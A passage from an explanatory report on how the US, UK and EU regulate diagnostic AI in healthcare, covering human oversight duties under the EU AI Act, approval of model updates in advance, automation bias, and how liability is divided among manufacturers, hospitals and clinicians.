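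For a product that combines device and exempt functions, the law lets the FDA consider how the exempt function affects the device function. In a diagnostic pipeline, the effect of the image analysis (the device function) on the advice (the exempt function) is more dangerous. To make a convincing safety case, a manufacturer should therefore test the advice on the image-analysis model's real output, including its errors, whether or not the FDA asks for it.

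The exemption also depends on whether the software lets a clinician check the basis for its recommendations, but a clinician who can check may not do so. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA discussed automation bias and reasoned that people making urgent decisions lack the time for an independent review. The same could be true of a clinician with hundreds of normal scans to get through, even though no single decision is urgent.

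The duties of American hospitals after they buy a product are less settled. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, write that it is unclear who should set the rules, validate the models and pay when things go wrong. The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, has issued guidance on responsible use with the Coalition for Health AI, a group led by clinicians that includes companies. The Joint Commission has influence over hospitals, but its guidance falls well short of the duty in DCB0160 to argue, hazard by hazard, that a specific system is safe in a specific place.

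### Approving updates in advance

A manufacturer normally has to make a new submission to the regulator before significantly changing a device. This discourages improvements to AI models, which developers could otherwise retrain every few months. Since 2022, American law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the product. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

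Such a plan has three parts. The first describes the intended changes. The second is a protocol that sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests and the results a new version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might interact.

The required results matter most, as the retinal system shows. Retraining it for the Cirrus scanner reduced its error rate from 16.4% to 9.8%. That would have been enough to let the retrained system into clinics under a plan that required only an improvement on the previous version, but not under one that required it to match its 5.5% error rate on the Topcon scanner. A plan should also have required a larger test, since the Cirrus test had only 61 scans.

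Even a strict plan tests only the software, not the clinician who reviews its output, but a better model can change the share of errors that clinicians correct, as in the invented two-stage example. Approval in advance spares the manufacturer a submission, but the hospital still needs notice of each update and time to rerun its own tests before it goes live.

The MHRA is following the American example. Burges Salmon reports that the MHRA will publish draft guidance on such plans by December 2026, with proposals for adaptive devices. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for systems that keep learning in use. A change does not trigger a new assessment if the manufacturer defined and documented it at the first assessment.

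### The European Union: oversight as a legal duty

The EU's AI Act is the most explicit of the three about human oversight. It treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that device law requires an outside body to assess. The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that provides information for diagnostic decisions in Class IIa or higher. Those classes require an outside assessment, so most image-based diagnostic AI will be high-risk.

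Article 14 obliges the manufacturer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Some measures can be part of the product, and the manufacturer can specify others for the hospital to carry out. The person in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
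- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

The list resembles what a reviewing clinician needs, and it includes automation bias, which few laws mention. But awareness of the bias does little to prevent it, as the physicians in Pakistan showed after 20 hours of training. Article 14 also doesn't specify how many errors an overseer should catch. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features, it requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it doesn't require this for a diagnosis.

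Article 26 covers the hospital, which the Act calls a deployer. The hospital must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must ensure that the input data it controls suit the system's purpose. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the manufacturer and the authorities. The article does not explicitly mention time, but a hospital could reasonably treat it as part of "support", because even a trained clinician with full authority oversees poorly with ten seconds per scan.

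The hospital must also keep the system's logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for breast screening, where a missed cancer may take two years to appear. By then, a hospital that kept logs for only six months would have deleted the record of what the AI showed the radiologist, and nobody could tell whether the software, the radiologist or both had missed the cancer.

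These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For uses that the Act lists separately, such as triage of emergency patients, it moved to 2 December 2027. The Act also largely exempts systems already on the market by those dates, unless their makers change the design significantly.

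Device law governs diagnostic software until then, and will continue to do so alongside the Act. Under it, a manufacturer should first remove a risk through design, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then rely on warnings and training. An automatic check that blocks scans from an untested machine therefore ranks above an instruction that a pathologist makes the final decision, which belongs in the last and weakest group. This is a problem for any argument that relies on the clinician.

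The Act lets a manufacturer put the evidence for both laws into one file and undergo one assessment, which avoids some duplication. But Arnold & Porter report that MedTech Europe, an industry association, fears legal uncertainty for devices that combine AI with fixed rules. For example, a device might use a network to label a scan and a written rule to turn the labels into a referral. Applying the oversight duties to the network alone would make little sense, since the clinician mostly sees the referral. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices out of the Act's direct requirements and setting equivalent ones through device law, which would change the hospital's position again.

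### How unclear is the law on liability?

When a patient comes to harm, the law of negligence and product liability determines who pays, not regulators' requirements. Negligence depends on whether somebody fell below a reasonable standard of care, and product liability on whether a product was defective.

The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) asked whether existing law could handle disputes over healthcare AI. Across the main groups of respondents, between 77% and 88% said that the law was insufficient or had gaps, where "gaps" meant that existing laws work in most cases but leave uncertainty in some. The groups divided sharply between these two answers. Among patients and the public, 75% called the law insufficient. Among health professionals, 50% chose "insufficient" and 36% chose "gaps". In industry, 62% chose "gaps" and 14% thought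 the law sufficient.

Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* describes the milder complaint as "significant gaps", but the survey question did not include the word "significant". The 761 respondents chose to take part, and two-thirds of those who gave their status answered as individuals. The result shows that people who care about the subject find the law unclear, but not how courts would decide a case.

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes* record that the commissioners agreed the uncertainty was a significant blocker to adoption. It is fairly settled in England and Wales, however, that AI has no legal personality, as the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and judges, has confirmed. A patient therefore cannot sue the software, and some person or organisation has to answer for what it did.

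### The clinician as a liability sink

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence* that clinicians will be held responsible for too much. A liability sink draws blame away from others, as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine's other parts. In the usual design, the software makes a recommendation and the clinician accepts or rejects it. This reduces the clinician's role to a quick check, but the clinician remains legally accountable for the decision without enough understanding of how the software reached its recommendation or enough practical control over it. Several of the paper's authors are York researchers who worked on the prostate safety case and the BIG argument.

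In the same invented example, the reviewing clinician signed off on all 19 missed patients, and for most of them the tissue map matched the wrong recommendation. A lawyer could correctly say in each case that the disease was visible on the raw scan and that the clinician had the right to look at it. But a hospital that gave clinicians time to read every raw scan in full would lose most of the time the software was meant to save.

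The clinician can also err by overriding the AI when it is right or following it when it is wrong. The MHRA asked its respondents about both cases. In hindsight, each looks like a failure of judgement. A clinician who fears blame may decide that following the software is easier to defend, and so stop catching its errors. Another may order extra tests for every patient.

In England, the liability sink for compensation is more often the hospital than the clinician. An NHS trust normally answers for its employees' negligence, and NHS Resolution's scheme, rather than the pathologist, pays the claim. The clinician can still lose their registration, and can suffer distress from having been involved in harming a patient, which Lawton and colleagues raise as the "second victim" problem.

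American law can push responsibility towards the clinician more directly. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which many states apply to drugs and devices, a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor. A manual that lists the software's weaknesses may therefore protect the company from failure-to-warn claims while doing less to protect the patient.

Lawton and colleagues want other designs, which let clinicians weigh a patient's preferences instead of checking an AI system's output. Such designs suit a choice between treatments better than they suit deciding whether a slide contains cancer, because preferences don't affect that answer.

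### Why the clinician should still answer for something

Removing the clinician's responsibility would create its own dangers. If clinicians faced no consequences for failing to repeat a poor image or ask a colleague, they would do these things less often when tired. Patients also want somebody to be answerable. In the MHRA's consultation, they expected a human clinician to check clinical decisions that involve AI.

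Recommendations published by Harvard Medical School are meant to keep this incentive without making one person bear all the responsibility. Clinicians would remain legally responsible for patient care, and companies would accept part of the liability if health systems adopt their tools widely and the tools cause harm.

The argument from incentives holds only as far as the clinician can do something about the error. Holding a pathologist responsible for ignoring a visible tumour may make the next pathologist look harder, but it will not improve the hospital's software if the error was a result that the software attached to the wrong patient. Medical Protection, which defends doctors in legal disputes, similarly told Healthcare Management that responsibility should lie with those best able to control or reduce a risk. It welcomed the commission's acceptance that professionals should not answer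 for risks they cannot realistically manage, but wanted more specific recommendations.

### Dividing responsibility by control

Applied to the four handoffs, that principle gives a fairly clear division.

| What went wrong | Who could best have prevented it | What they should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| A scanner upgrade shifted the AI's scores | The hospital, if the manufacturer had warned that upgrades matter | A check on local images before and after the upgrade |
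| The model missed disease on a clear image from a supported scanner | The manufacturer | Tests with enough diseased cases of that kind |
| A result reached the wrong record | Whoever built the connection | A test with slides of known identity |
| The clinician dismissed a correct flag on obvious disease | The clinician | Reasons recorded at the time |
| The clinician accepted a wrong all-clear while reading at twice the planned speed | The hospital | Workload limits, and records of reading times |
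| The referral letter went astray | The hospital | A system that reports unanswered referrals |

Real cases will be less clear-cut, because a tumour that the AI left unmarked may be faint, and the pathologist may be new or have a long list of cases. A court would then have to apportion blame and, like a safety case, would need evidence of what the clinician saw, when they saw it and what a competent colleague would have done.

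The commission's proposal to allocate responsibilities by contract would help a hospital and a manufacturer settle such disputes between themselves. A contract cannot take away the patient's right to claim, and the clinician is usually not a party to it. A small hospital may also have little power to change a large company's standard terms. Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports that the government has said it will work with the Patient Safety Commissioner on access to redress. This matters because a patient should not have to work out which of three organisations made the mistake before anyone will pay.

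The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make claims against manufacturers easier. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A court can also presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult for the patient to prove. It remains uncertain whether Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers software that a hospital downloads. A patient harmed by the same error could therefore have a stronger claim against the manufacturer in the EU than in Britain.

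A deployment safety case could become evidence in such a dispute. If a hospital rated mismatched results as a moderate risk and accepted them, the safety case shows that it knew about the risk. This may tempt managers to keep the hazard log vague, which would defeat its purpose. The safety case also gives clinicians some protection. If it credits their review with catching 40% of the AI's misses, the hospital has admitted that a competent person will miss the other 60%.
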